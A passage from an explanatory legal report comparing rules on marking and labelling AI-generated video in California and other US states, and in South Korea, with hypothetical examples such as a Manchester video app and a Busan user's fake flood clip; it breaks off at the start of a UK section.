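These duties cover only data that complies or interoperates with widely adopted specifications from an established standards body, so a platform can ignore a watermark that only its maker's detector can read. A large platform will have to tell viewers that AI made the Manchester app's clip of the mayor if the clip arrives with a C2PA manifest, but not if an earlier service stripped the manifest and left only a proprietary watermark.

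### Cameras and phones

The last set of duties concerns genuine recordings and applies to cameras, voice recorders and phones that a manufacturer first produces for sale in California on or after 1 January 2028, when the duties begin. The device must embed a latent disclosure by default and let its owner choose whether to include one that gives the manufacturer's name, the device's name and version number, and the time and date. A company that only assembles devices is exempt. Manufacturers must comply only as far as is technically feasible and compatible with widely adopted standards.

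This should gradually make it easier to show that a recording is authentic. But people keep phones for years, and a witness or a journalist's source may turn the disclosure off for safety. Long after 2028, the absence of a mark will therefore still be weak evidence of whether a video is authentic.

### Bills and proposals in the 2026 session

Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026) lists one veto among the technology bills it followed, and that bill concerned the sale of sensitive personal information, not AI labelling. Several proposed changes to the AI Transparency Act were dropped during drafting. CalMatters (2026) reproduces the earlier versions of AB 2713.

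| Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|
| End the user threshold and the visible-label option | Enacted in SB 1000 |
| Revise the duties of large platforms | Enacted in AB 2713 |
| Raise the penalty from $5,000 to $5,500 per violation | Dropped from AB 2713 |
| Exempt accessibility products designed to prevent people from saving their output | Dropped from SB 1000, which instead exempts assistive technology until 2029 |
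| Exempt business-to-business services, as TechNet asked | Not adopted |

The governor also signed two related bills outside the Act. SB 1111 extends the law on a person's voice and likeness to highly realistic digital replicas. SB 1050 requires a clear and conspicuous disclosure when an advertisement prominently features a "synthetic performer", meaning a realistic AI-generated person who can't be identified as anyone real. *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, an alert from the law firm Wiley (2026), gives 1 January as the usual start date for new California laws. A Los Angeles agency that made the invented fisherman the star of a tourism advert would probably need a visible notice from the start of 2027.

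## Other US rules: federal law, other states and free speech limits

No federal statute requires companies or their users to mark or label AI-generated video in general. Federal law deals with particular harms, mainly intimate deepfakes and consumer deception. Most marking and labelling duties come from the states, whose laws on election videos have fared badly in court.

### Intimate deepfakes and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

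The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person online without consent. It covers real images and "digital forgeries", meaning images made or altered with AI or other technology that a reasonable person could not tell from authentic ones. For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors have to prove that:

- the person shown did not consent to publication;
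- the person had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting;
- the content is not a matter of public concern;
- the publisher intended harm, or the publication caused it.

A different test applies to images of children, based on whether the publisher intended to humiliate, harass or gratify. Threatening to publish a forgery can also be an offence.

The Act does not require labels. Labelling such imagery is no defence under the EU's bans and a weak one under the Act, although a defendant might argue that a large "AI-generated" caption makes a clip distinguishable from real footage.

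Since 19 May 2026, public websites and apps that mainly host user-generated content must also let people request the removal of intimate images published without their consent. A valid request needs a signature, enough information to find the image, a good-faith statement that the person did not consent, and contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. A cropped or mirrored copy is arguably not identical, so a victim may have to send several requests.

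The Manchester app probably falls outside the removal duty as long as it only returns clips to the user who asked for them. If the company added a public feed where users could post their clips, it would probably need a removal process.

The Act punishes publication and threats but doesn't cover the tools that make the images. Minnesota does, through a ban on AI nudification technology. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), legislators passed the ban by 197 votes to 1, and it became law on 7 May 2026. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the ban was due to start. A judge refused to halt it on 31 July and again in September, reasoning that a company that truly feared irreparable harm would have sued sooner. Whether the ban is constitutional remains undecided, although a guest on MPR News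 (2026) thought a law on intimate images would be much easier to defend than one on political speech.

### Deceptive video and consumer protection

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A video is deceptive, whatever tool made it, if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their decisions. An advertiser that uses AI to generate footage of its product sealing a leaking roof faces the same legal risk as one that fakes the scene with a hidden pump.

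A more specific Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule, in force since October 2024, bans testimonials that misrepresent whether the person giving them exists or has used the product. If the Lisbon travel agency advertised to Americans and had its invented fisherman praise a boat tour he supposedly took, that would be a fake testimonial. A small "AI" icon in the corner would be unlikely to make it legal, because viewers could still believe that a real customer had enjoyed the tour. If he only described the harbour, the general ban on deception would still apply.

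Congress has not written rules for AI in election campaigns either. The Federal Election Commission declined to create any in September 2024, saying that the existing ban on fraudulently impersonating candidates applies regardless of the technology used. Two years later, Shapanka still found no federal rules and no consensus among the states (*What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*).

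### Bills in Congress

The best-known federal proposal is the NO FAKES Act, which members of both parties reintroduced in April 2025. It would give people control over realistic digital replicas of their voice and likeness, with exceptions for uses such as news, documentaries and satire. Platforms would have to remove unauthorised replicas after receiving a notice. Because the bill would give people a right to refuse replicas, a disclaimer that AI made the replica would be no defence.

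The COPIED Act, also reintroduced in April 2025, is closer to a marking law. It would direct a federal standards agency to develop provenance standards, require makers of generative tools to let users attach provenance information, and ban people from removing it. Users would decide whether to attach the information, whereas California requires the provider to add it to every clip.

Both bills were still in committee at the start of 2026. Any bill that does not become law before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

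### Washington's provenance law

Of the other states, Washington has the law closest to California's. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute House Bill 1170* (2026), which the governor approved on 24 March 2026, requires large providers to include provenance data in video, images and audio from 1 February 2027. The data can be a watermark or metadata, and must let users assess whether the provider's system created or materially altered the content.

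The law covers a system that has more than one million monthly users and that consumers in Washington can use for personal purposes. Those users do not have to live in Washington, so the Manchester app qualifies with its 3 million users worldwide. The Madrid studio does not qualify yet, and its business customers would not count anyway, because the law excludes business-to-business uses, sales and licensing. TechNet sought the same exemption in California but did not get it.

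Washington State requires neither a visible label nor a detection tool. The Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report* says a committee removed the requirements for a detection tool and latent disclosures from an earlier version, so summaries of that version overstate the duties. Users must still be able to assess the data, so a provider without a public detector should use metadata that other software can check.

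The durability requirement is weak. Providers must use commercially and technically reasonable methods to make the data difficult to remove, and the law deems a commonly supported standard such as C2PA sufficient. A company could therefore comply by attaching only a C2PA manifest, even though many platforms strip it. This gives providers certainty, but people who see a reposted clip may not receive the data.

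Washington and California do not require provenance data for minor modifications. Washington's list of these is longer and includes filters and resampling, but it covers only changes that leave the perceived content and meaning largely intact. Darkening a street scene until day looks like night might therefore require provenance data in Washington, although California exempts it. A provider that already marks such edits for the EU does not need to add anything for Washington.

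### Synthetic performers in New York

New York's synthetic performer law regulates advertisers instead of toolmakers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 11 December 2025, and it took effect on 9 June 2026. Anyone who produces or creates an advertisement must conspicuously disclose any synthetic performer they know it contains. Like California's SB 1050, the law covers only performers who are not recognisable as a real person.

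Under New York law, a gym in Brooklyn that uses the Manchester app to generate a trainer for an advert has to disclose that the trainer is synthetic. If the gym cloned a real, recognisable trainer, that person's rights over their own likeness would apply instead of this law. The Manchester company has no duty under the law when the gym makes the advert.

The law does not prescribe the wording, size or position of the notice. It exempts audio adverts, the use of AI only to translate a human performer's words, and adverts for films, games and similar works if the advert uses the synthetic performer in the same way as the work does. California will soon have a similar duty, so a national advertiser would be sensible to use one notice for both states.

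### Election deepfake laws

More than half of the states have passed laws on election deepfakes, according to a count by the campaign group Public Citizen that The Washington Times (2026) reported in January. Some ban certain clips, and others allow them with a disclaimer.

Montana's SB 25, which legislators passed in 2025, is of the second kind. According to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026), it applies to AI-generated content that depicts a candidate or party with intent to injure their reputation or otherwise deceive a voter. Campaigns may not run such advertisements within 60 days of an election without a prescribed disclaimer. If a campaign used the Manchester app to show an opponent endorsing a tax she had always opposed, this law would require the disclaimer in October but not in March.

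| State law | Who has the duty | Became law | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington HB 1170 | Providers with more than one million monthly users | 24 March 2026 | Starts on 1 February 2027 |
| New York synthetic performer law | Whoever produces or creates the advertisement | 11 December 2025 | In force since 9 June 2026 |
| Montana SB 25 | Whoever runs the election advertisement | 2025 | In use by the 2026 primaries; a judge has blocked enforcement against two plaintiffs |

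### The free speech objection

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict or compel speech. A disclaimer rule can do both, because it requires speakers to include a statement and penalises them if they leave it out. If a law applies to speech because of its subject or message, courts call it content-based and usually apply *strict scrutiny*. The government must then show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, and few laws meet this test.

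Speech does not lose First Amendment protection just because it is false. States may punish defamation and fraud, but these generally require actual harm. Many election deepfake laws, however, apply when a clip might harm a candidate's prospects.

Courts are more lenient towards rules that require commercial disclosures. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision on lawyers' advertising, the government may require purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. In 2018, the Court's *NIFLA* decision struck down notices that California required from pregnancy centres. Lawfare explains that this decision put new emphasis on the word "uncontroversial" and made disclosure laws harder to defend.

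### Kohls v. Bonta

The leading case on political labels began in July 2024, when Christopher Kohls posted a parody campaign advert in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". California then passed AB 2839, which restricted materially deceptive election content likely to harm a candidate. Kohls sued within minutes of the governor signing it, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), an account of the case by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

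On 29 August 2025, Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held AB 2839 unconstitutional in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). He accepted that protecting elections was a compelling interest, but found that the law discriminated by singling out election topics, by punishing fakes that hurt a candidate but not flattering ones, and by treating candidates and broadcasters more leniently than other speakers. He also found that the state had failed to show that fact-checking and counter-speech would be inadequate.

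California argued that satirists could still publish with a disclaimer. The required text was so large that it would often have filled the whole screen, and the judge concluded that it "would kill the joke". He also found the law vague, partly because the state's lawyer would not say whether it covered the Harris video.

The state offered to drop the size requirement, but Judge Mendez replied that the remaining rule would label satire while leaving malicious fakes unlabelled. This part of the ruling might allow a law requiring a smaller label on all deceptive clips. Such a law would still single out content by its message, however, and the judge rejected the argument that courts should review campaign disclosure rules less strictly.

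Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's law on 30 January, even though it applied to advertisements and expressly allowed them with a disclaimer. *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, quotes her decision at length. The disclaimer had to stay on screen throughout a video, in letters at least as large as any other text, and an altered clip also had to cite its original sources. Park found that counter-speech and voter education were less restrictive options. The state's expert had objected mainly that education would cost more, but courts do not accept that as a reason for restricting speech.

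In September 2026, Judge Susan Watters barred Montana from enforcing its AI campaign ad law against Dan Bartel, a former legislator, and a political committee whose advertising he coordinates (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*). They had argued in their complaint, quoted in Kiowa County Press' *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law*, that the disclaimer forced speakers to brand their own protected messages. A legislator whose own complaint preceded the lawsuit disagreed, saying that the mailer in dispute was false and that its sender had broken the law.

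Three trial judges have reached similar results, which is strong evidence of how such laws fare in court, but their rulings do not bind other courts. Judge Mendez's order and the Montana order each protect only the named plaintiffs. Another Montana campaign that left out the disclaimer would have a good defence but no court order to rely on.

### Minnesota's ban and X Corp.'s challenge

Minnesota's 2023 ban on election deepfakes covers material so realistic that a reasonable person would believe someone said or did something they did not. The ban is still enforceable, for reasons largely unrelated to whether it is constitutional.

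Kohls also challenged this law, along with Mary Franson, a state representative who had shared his video. On 9 February 2026 the Eighth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for the region, upheld a refusal to block the law while the case continues. It held that Kohls lacked standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake to bring the claim. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026), the judges reasoned that the ban did not cover his video because the title identified it as parody. Franson did have standing because she had reshared the video without any label (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). But she lost because she had waited 16 months after the law passed to ask for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

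The plaintiffs asked for a rehearing in March and objected that the title does not appear in the video itself. Their objection is reasonable, because anyone can download the clip and post it under another title. Still, the ruling makes a voluntary label useful to a satirist in Minnesota, because it may take a clip outside the ban.

X Corp., the owner of the social platform X, sued separately. In July 2025 a judge paused its constitutional claims until the Kohls appeal ended but let its claim under Section 230, the federal law on platforms' immunity, proceed, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison* records that in December 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino denied X an early ruling in its favour for lack of standing. According to FindLaw, X had not shown that the law had injured it or was likely to,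 because the company was unlikely to spread deepfakes with the recklessness needed to violate the law. No court in either case has decided whether Minnesota's ban violates the First Amendment.

### Section 230 and platforms

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information provided by others. It has been the more effective argument against laws that make platforms police deepfakes.

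California's AB 2655, the companion to AB 2839, would have required large platforms to block deceptive election content. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports that Judge Mendez ruled in August 2025 that Section 230 overrode it. In September 2025 the state appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The platforms and satirists filed their answer in March 2026.

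This immunity protects a video generator much less, because Section 230 covers liability for other people's information and the Manchester app helps to create every clip it returns. The immunity might matter more when California's duties for large platforms begin in January 2027. A platform could argue that requiring notices on users' clips treats it as the publisher of those clips. The state could answer that the rule requires an accurate notice about data already in the file, and that the platform can still carry or remove the clip. The state's argument seems stronger, since AB 2655, which failed, was about removing content, but the question is untested.

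### Why provenance duties are easier to defend

A duty to embed provenance data avoids most of the faults that judges found in the election laws. It applies whatever a video's topic or viewpoint, and nobody has to predict whether a clip will harm a candidate. The data does not appear on screen, so it does not interfere with satire. The duty falls on companies that sell or offer a product, and they must state a fact about how the product made the file.

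California strengthened its position against free speech challenges in September, when SB 1000 dropped the visible-label option. Washington's law is also easier to defend because it does not require providers to include information about an identifiable person. A mark that revealed who made an anonymous political video would raise a much more serious objection.

These duties could still be challenged on free speech grounds. In 2024, in another case that X Corp. brought against California, the Ninth Circuit held that even a pure transparency measure faces strict scrutiny if it compels non-commercial speech. A parody is non-commercial speech, and the mark is embedded in it, so a provider could argue that the state is making it write a statement into its customer's work. The state could reply that the statement describes the tool, not the customer's message, and that few viewers will ever read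 it. But the fewer people read the data, the harder it is for the state to show that the duty prevents deception.

The closest test so far is xAI's challenge to California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of the data used to train their systems. xAI claims that this compels speech. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal found that the law probably does not violate the First Amendment, as reported in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The Knight First Amendment Institute has urged the court to apply a relaxed standard to accurate information about commercial products. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that experts fear a broad ruling for xAI could undo disclosure laws well beyond training data.

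Provenance duties look somewhat safer from legal challenge than AB 2013, since they don't require companies to reveal trade secrets or much beyond the fact that their system made a file. But a Ninth Circuit ruling that strict scrutiny applies to factual disclosures by AI companies would threaten the marking laws in both California and Washington, since the court covers both states.

### The federal campaign against state AI laws

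On 11 December 2025, the day New York's synthetic performer law was signed, President Trump signed an executive order against what he considered excessive state regulation of AI. In it, he told the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that make models alter truthful outputs or compel companies to disclose information in breach of the First Amendment. He also threatened some states' broadband funding and asked the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission to consider whether federal rules could displace state ones.

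Overriding a state statute, which lawyers call *preemption*, takes an act of Congress, a valid federal rule made under such an act, or a court decision, so an executive order is not enough. Congress had already declined to override state AI laws in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on them from a budget bill. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws that placed undue burdens on AI. It also recommended federal protection against unauthorised digital replicas.

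Supporters of preemption argue that AI services cross state lines and that fifty sets of rules favour companies with large legal departments. State laws do differ, as Washington's user threshold and business exemption show. Opponents reply that Congress has no marking law to replace the state ones, so preemption now would leave most American viewers dependent on voluntary marking by providers.

The complaint that state laws form a patchwork is fairly weak for marks, because a provider that meets California's standard already meets nearly all of Washington's requirements. It is stronger for election disclaimers, where the required wording, letter size and period covered can differ from state to state.

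Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. A bill that only blocks state laws is unlikely to pass, but a federal marking standard that replaced them could win support from both parties. It would still need the president's signature. Until Congress acts, the Manchester company has to treat the state laws as valid and have its provenance data ready for Washington State by 1 February.

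## Notifying users and labelling output in South Korea

South Korea is the only one of the four jurisdictions that expects the company behind a video tool to put a visible label on realistic clips that leave its service. In the EU that label is the deployer's job, and in September California stopped requiring providers even to offer one. The Korean rule comes from Article 31 of the AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, which the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) titles in English "Obligation to ensure AI transparency". It gives AI business operators three duties:

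- Advance notice. Before people use a service, the operator tells them that it runs on generative AI.
- Labelling of output. The operator indicates that generative AI produced the result.
- Clear notice of realistic output. If sound, images or video are hard to tell from reality, the operator says so in a way that users clearly recognise.

The Act states these duties in general terms. Article 23 of its enforcement decree, which is binding, lists the permitted methods. The science ministry's transparency guidelines explain how these methods apply to particular kinds of product. The guidelines are not binding, but they contain most of what a video service needs to know.

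The Korean word *pyosi* can mean a mark or a label, and English summaries usually translate both senses as "labelling". A statement that Korea "requires labelling" may therefore refer only to a hidden watermark.

### Telling users before they start

An operator can give advance notice in its terms of use, in a contract, during sign-up or on the screen, according to Shin & Kim. A business that offers the service on its own premises can put up a sign.

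Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) explains that operators are exempt from some or all of the notice and labelling duties if they use generative AI only for their own internal business, or if its use is apparent, for instance from the product's name or on-screen text. An app called "AI Video Maker" could probably do without a separate notice. Relying on the name to leave downloaded clips unlabelled would be unwise, however, because someone who receives a clip in a group chat never sees the app.

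Advance notice achieves little for a video generator, since anyone who types a description and gets a video back knows that AI made it. It is more useful in a product where the AI is less obvious, such as a photo album that animates old portraits.

### Inside the service and outside it

Under the guidelines, an operator can label video that people watch inside a service either in the clip or in the interface around it. For example, a chatbot can display a logo in the chat window, and a game can announce at login that its voices are synthetic. For video that people download or share outside the service, the operator must label the file itself, even if the user has already seen a notice on the screen, because the interface doesn't accompany the file.

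If nobody would mistake an exported video for reality, the operator can use either a label, such as a logo on part of the screen or a notice at the start, or a mark, such as a watermark or metadata. An operator that uses a mark must also tell the user about it in text or speech at least once, at the time of download. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* gives animated webtoons as an example of output that can carry an invisible watermark.

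For realistic AI-generated video, the guidelines require a notice that viewers can see or hear, so an invisible mark alone is not enough.

| Video | Watched in the service | Downloaded or shared |
|---|---|---|
| Not realistic, such as a cartoon | Label in the clip or the interface | Visible label, or an invisible mark plus one notice at download |
| Realistic | Label in the clip or the interface that users clearly recognise | Visible label throughout playback |
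| Realistic, in an artistic or creative work | Notice that does not spoil the work | Notice that does not spoil the work, for instance before it starts |

The decree is slightly looser than the guidelines. For realistic output, it accepts a notice that users can readily perceive visually, audibly or "via software". A company could argue that this allows metadata alone if a player or platform reads the data and displays a badge. The argument is weak for exported clips because much software does not read the metadata, which leaves users with no notice they can perceive.

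The decree also requires operators to consider their main users' age, physical abilities and social circumstances. An app popular with people in their seventies might need larger text, and one that blind people use might need a spoken notice.

The EU and California both require a public detection tool, but none of the three Korean duties does. A provider that complied only with Korean law could therefore embed a watermark that nobody outside the company could read.

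### Does the logo have to stay on screen?

Shin & Kim, citing South Korea's guidelines, say that when a user exports a realistic AI-generated video, the operator must visibly indicate its AI origin throughout playback, for example with a logo. An exported cartoon can instead have a notice in its opening seconds or an invisible mark, and artistic works have a lighter rule.

The requirement appears in the guidelines but not in the decree, which requires only that users clearly recognise the notice. An operator that labelled only the first three seconds of a realistic clip could claim to have followed the decree, but it would have to explain how someone who received a copy without those seconds could recognise the notice.

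The guidelines are less demanding about audio, requiring only one brief statement at the start of the file. Anyone can cut that statement off, so the rule is hard to justify for cloned voices, which are at least as easy to misuse as video.

A provider would not be following the guidelines if it let users remove visible watermarks, as Google has, and exported realistic clips in Korea with only the invisible watermark.

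### A 15-second clip from screen to download

Suppose a user in Busan asks the Manchester app for a 15-second clip of floodwater pouring into a metro station while a reporter describes the scene. There has been no flood, and the result looks like television news. The company would proceed as follows:

1. During sign-up, the app states that it uses generative AI. A line in the terms of use would also do, though fewer people would read it.
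2. The app plays the finished clip with the words "AI-generated" next to the picture. The frames themselves can stay clean because the user is still inside the service. The clip is realistic, so the words should remain in view and not sit behind an information button.
3. The user taps "download". The app now draws a logo into the frames for all 15 seconds, since the words beside the player will not travel with the file. It does the same if the user taps "share".
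4. The app adds the watermark and metadata that it needs for the EU and California. In Korea these are a useful extra for this clip, but they cannot replace the logo.

If the user had asked for a cartoon of the same flood, the company could have left out the logo, embedded the watermark and displayed a one-sentence notice at download.

Screen recordings are harder to classify. 문 (2026), in *AI로 만든 게임 스샷도 워터마크 표시하나요?*, reports on a seminar where a lawyer from the firm Hwawoo discussed games with built-in tools for saving screenshots and clips. In her view, watermarking every such file would be almost technically impossible and would go further than the law's purpose requires. She advised game companies to show a general notice on the loading screen and keep internal records of where they use AI.

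That advice is sensible for a game in which AI drew a few backgrounds, although the guidelines' rule on exported output contains no obvious exception for it. It would not help the Manchester company, because the purpose of a video generator is to make clips that people can save and share, whereas players record a game to remember how they played.

### Films and other artistic works

If realistic output is an artistic or creative work, the operator may give notice in a way that does not interfere with its display or enjoyment. According to Shin & Kim, the notice can appear at a different time from the main content or take a non-visible form. For example, a short film could open with a title card and then run without a logo.

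Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled?* reports that deepfakes must carry human-recognisable labels "without exception". This overstates the rule, because Article 31 provides lighter treatment for art. The Korean exception also lacks the word "evidently", which considerably narrows the equivalent EU exception.

The duty to label falls on the maker of the tool, who often cannot know whether a clip is art. A realistic clip of a flood could be the opening of a disaster film or a hoax, so a general-purpose app should put an AI logo on every realistic export. A service that works only for film studios has a much better case for delivering footage without the logo and giving notice in another form.

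In the guidelines' example of de-ageing, the company that develops the technology and the company that offers it to film-makers both have transparency duties. The film's producer is only a user, so it has none, and neither does the streaming service that shows the film. As a result, the film-makers receive a notice about the de-aged face they requested, but the audience may receive none. In the EU, the producer would be the deployer and would have to tell viewers.

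### After the clip leaves the app

The Busan user can crop out the logo and post the clip without breaching the AI Basic Act. According to Shin & Kim, the law provides no basis for penalising anyone except an AI business operator for removing a mark or label during distribution.

Platforms are in much the same position. At a seminar on 16 November, Park Ji-yeon of the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee pointed out that social networks and streaming services have no clear duty to keep labels in place (홍, 2026, *AI 생성물 표시, 유통 플랫폼 책임은 공백…”별도 법률로 규율해야*). Park wants a separate statute for them instead of an amendment to the AI Basic Act. A bill along those lines, introduced on 18 June 2026, would amend the Network Act, Korea's main law on online services (Digital Policy Alert, *Bill amending Network Act including provisions on preservation of AI-generated labels*).

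Other laws apply to the people who make and post videos, and most of these laws depend on the video's content or purpose.

### Advertisements with synthetic people

In December 2025 the government announced that all AI-generated advertisements would need labels from 2026, after a surge in adverts that used deepfakes to impersonate experts and celebrities. OECD's *South Korea Imposes Labeling Rules on AI-Generated Deceptive Ads* (2025) describes the plan, but "Imposes" in the title is premature. After the AI Basic Act took effect, Shin & Kim still described a labelling duty for those who publish adverts as a proposal in a bill to amend the Network Act. Advertisers should check whether such a bill has passed before treating the general duty as law.

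A narrower rule is in force for advertising. On 1 June 2026 the Korea Fair Trade Commission, which enforces advertising law, added "virtual persons" to its guidelines on endorsements and testimonials. According to Chambers' *KFTC Amends Regulations and Guidelines on AI-Related Advertising*, a video must show words such as "Virtual Person" close to the synthetic endorser for as long as the endorser is on screen, and a blog post must carry the disclosure in its title or at the start of the text.

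If the Lisbon travel agency showed its invented fisherman to Korean customers, it would need to display those words beside him throughout his recommendation. An "AI" logo in the corner would probably not be enough, because it wouldn't identify the man as virtual and wouldn't be next to him. The rule applies to endorsers, so an advert that showed a generated harbour but had no one making a recommendation would not need the words.

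Even with a label, the advert could be unlawful under South Korea's Fair Labeling and Advertising Act if the fisherman praised a tour he never took, as it could be under US law. Chambers gives the example of a virtual consumer whose before-and-after testimonial exaggerates what a product does.

### Election videos

South Korea's election law is much stricter than the American state laws that judges have struck down. Since 29 January 2024, Article 82-8 of the Public Official Election Act has banned realistic AI-made sound, images and video for campaigning during the 90 days before an election. The ban applies to everyone, including private individuals, even if the material is labelled. Outside that period, campaigners may use such material if they disclose that it is artificial and made by AI.

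The ban for the local elections of 3 June 2026 began on 5 March. In February, a volunteer could have used the Manchester app to show a mayoral candidate opening an imaginary hospital and published the clip with a label. The volunteer would have needed to check that the app's own logo met the election law's requirements. Publishing the same clip in April would have been a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison, even with the logo.

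Under a total ban, officials do not have to judge whether a label is large enough or a clip is misleading. But the ban also prohibits harmless uses, such as a video showing a candidate, with her approval, using sign language she never learned.

### Sexual deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes are also illegal whether or not they are labelled. Article 14-2 of the Act on Special Cases Concerning the Punishment of Sexual Crimes covers anyone who edits or synthesises a person's face, body or voice into sexual material against that person's will. Until October 2024, prosecutors had to show that the maker intended to distribute the result. The National Assembly then removed that condition and raised the maximum sentence to seven years. It also made possessing, buying, storing or watching such material an offence, with a maximum sentence of three years.

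These offences cover more conduct than the AI Act's new bans or the American TAKE IT DOWN Act. Making an AI-generated sexual clip of a real person is a crime even if the maker shows it to nobody, and so is knowingly watching one. Because the offences protect real people, a clip of an invented adult probably falls outside them, though South Korea's obscenity laws may still apply.

### False and manipulated information

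The newest rules for people who post videos are amendments to the Network Act that took effect on 7 July 2026. They cover false and manipulated information, whether or not AI made it. 유 (2026) reports in *내 SNS 글도 문제되나"…허위정보 규제 주요 내용은* that a YouTuber with 100,000 subscribers can be liable for increased damages and that the government does not itself decide what is false.

Some of those decisions fall to the Korea Internet Self-governance Organization (KISO), an industry body. By 1 October it had asked its members to delete or block three items, the first it had judged false or manipulated under the amended law. One involved an AI-made fake newspaper that distorted the history of the 1980 Gwangju uprising, according to 변 (2026), in *KISO 허위조작정보 조치 사례 나왔다…입법조사처는 “규제 재정비 필요”*. Critics say the system puts Korean platforms at a disadvantage because YouTube applies its own policies. The National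 Assembly's research service doubts that a private body can judge every case and favours a separate law.

This is probably the law that matters most to the Busan user. A fake news report of a flood could count as manipulated information even though the AI Basic Act does not require the user to label it. Leaving the app's logo in place would make it easier to argue that the clip was not meant to deceive, but the report would still be false.

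### Too broad, too weak or aimed at the wrong people

Companies are still unsure how to comply. By September 2026, 212 of the 461 online queries to the ministry's help desk were about transparency, more than any other subject (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). One complaint is that an invisible watermark saves no effort because the operator must still give a notice in text or speech.

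A one-sentence notice beside a download button is easy to add, but it reaches only the user who has just generated the video, not the people who will later see it, so its benefit is unclear.

A lawyer quoted in the same article thinks the companies that develop models should have the duty to watermark, since many services built on those models are technically unable to add a watermark. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) describes a bill to that effect, introduced on 26 July by Ahn Cheol-soo, an opposition legislator. Developers would add machine-readable marks, and service operators would add labels that people can recognise. The bill would bring Korea closer to the EU's separation of marks from labels, although in the EU the deployer adds the label.

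Another bill, proposed by Kim Woo-young and 16 other legislators on 8 July, would exempt simple editing such as colour correction and background generation. An exemption would be useful because the current Act has no list of minor edits like California's. But including background generation is risky, because putting a real politician in front of a burning building changes the meaning of a clip, and the EU would expect a mark on it.

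Analysts abroad have broader objections. The American trade association CCIA listed the transparency duties among its serious concerns about the draft decree. *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, asks the National Assembly to narrow the Act's definition of an AI system. That would not change the duties of video services, since any plausible definition covers them. The report's Korean edition adds that labelling requirements create administrative work without making companies genuinely accountable. This criticism applies quite well to the notice at download, but a logo that stays on a fake news report gives viewers information they would otherwise lack.

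Other critics think the law does too little. When the government published the draft decree, Lee (2025) reported in *S. Korea* that some called it "effectively unregulated" while others thought it would harm competitiveness. Those who wanted more regulation objected to its limited scope, its neglect of human rights and the delay before any penalties. The ministry still confirmed in January that it would defer fines for at least a year.

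The ministry has replied that watermarks are "a minimum safety measure" against the misuse of deepfakes and follow a global trend, according to Asia Business Daily. Kim Kyung-man, the ministry's director general for AI policy, told Digital Today that the ministry was trying to "establish minimal norms" without a precedent to follow. The ministry has also promised to refine the guidelines as companies gain experience.

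This is a reasonable answer to companies that find the duties too heavy, since most of them can comply with a logo and a sentence of text, but a poor one to critics who think the law is too weak, because they object to how little it requires. Their strongest argument is that the Act requires an app to put a logo on the flood clip, but does not require the person who removes it to frighten a city, or the platform that spreads the result, to keep it there.

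Some of these rules may change soon. *EU, AI법 투명성 구체화…"한국, 책임 주체·면제 기준 보완 필요* (김, 2026) reports calls for Korea to follow the EU in specifying who is responsible at the development, operation and distribution stages and what is exempt. The ministry has scheduled a public hearing for December on reforms to the AI Basic Act. According to 홍, a study group has met 49 times since March to prepare the reforms, and the main proposal is to revise the categories of people and companies that the Act binds. The broadcasting and media regulator separately planned to seek views in late November or early December on a law to protect AI users.

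The Manchester company has little reason to wait for the outcome. Because it develops its own model and runs the service, Ahn's bill would require it to provide both the mark and the label.

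## Releasing a video model in the UK without a general labelling law

If the Manchester company sold a version of its app only to British users, that version could lawfully produce realistic clips with no logo, watermark or metadata. The UK has no general requirement to label AI-generated content, as the government confirmed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Under British law, whether a clip is lawful depends on what it shows, who publishes it and whether it harms or misleads anybody. Most of the rules apply equally to camera footage, and a label is seldom a complete defence.

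### The Online Safety Act

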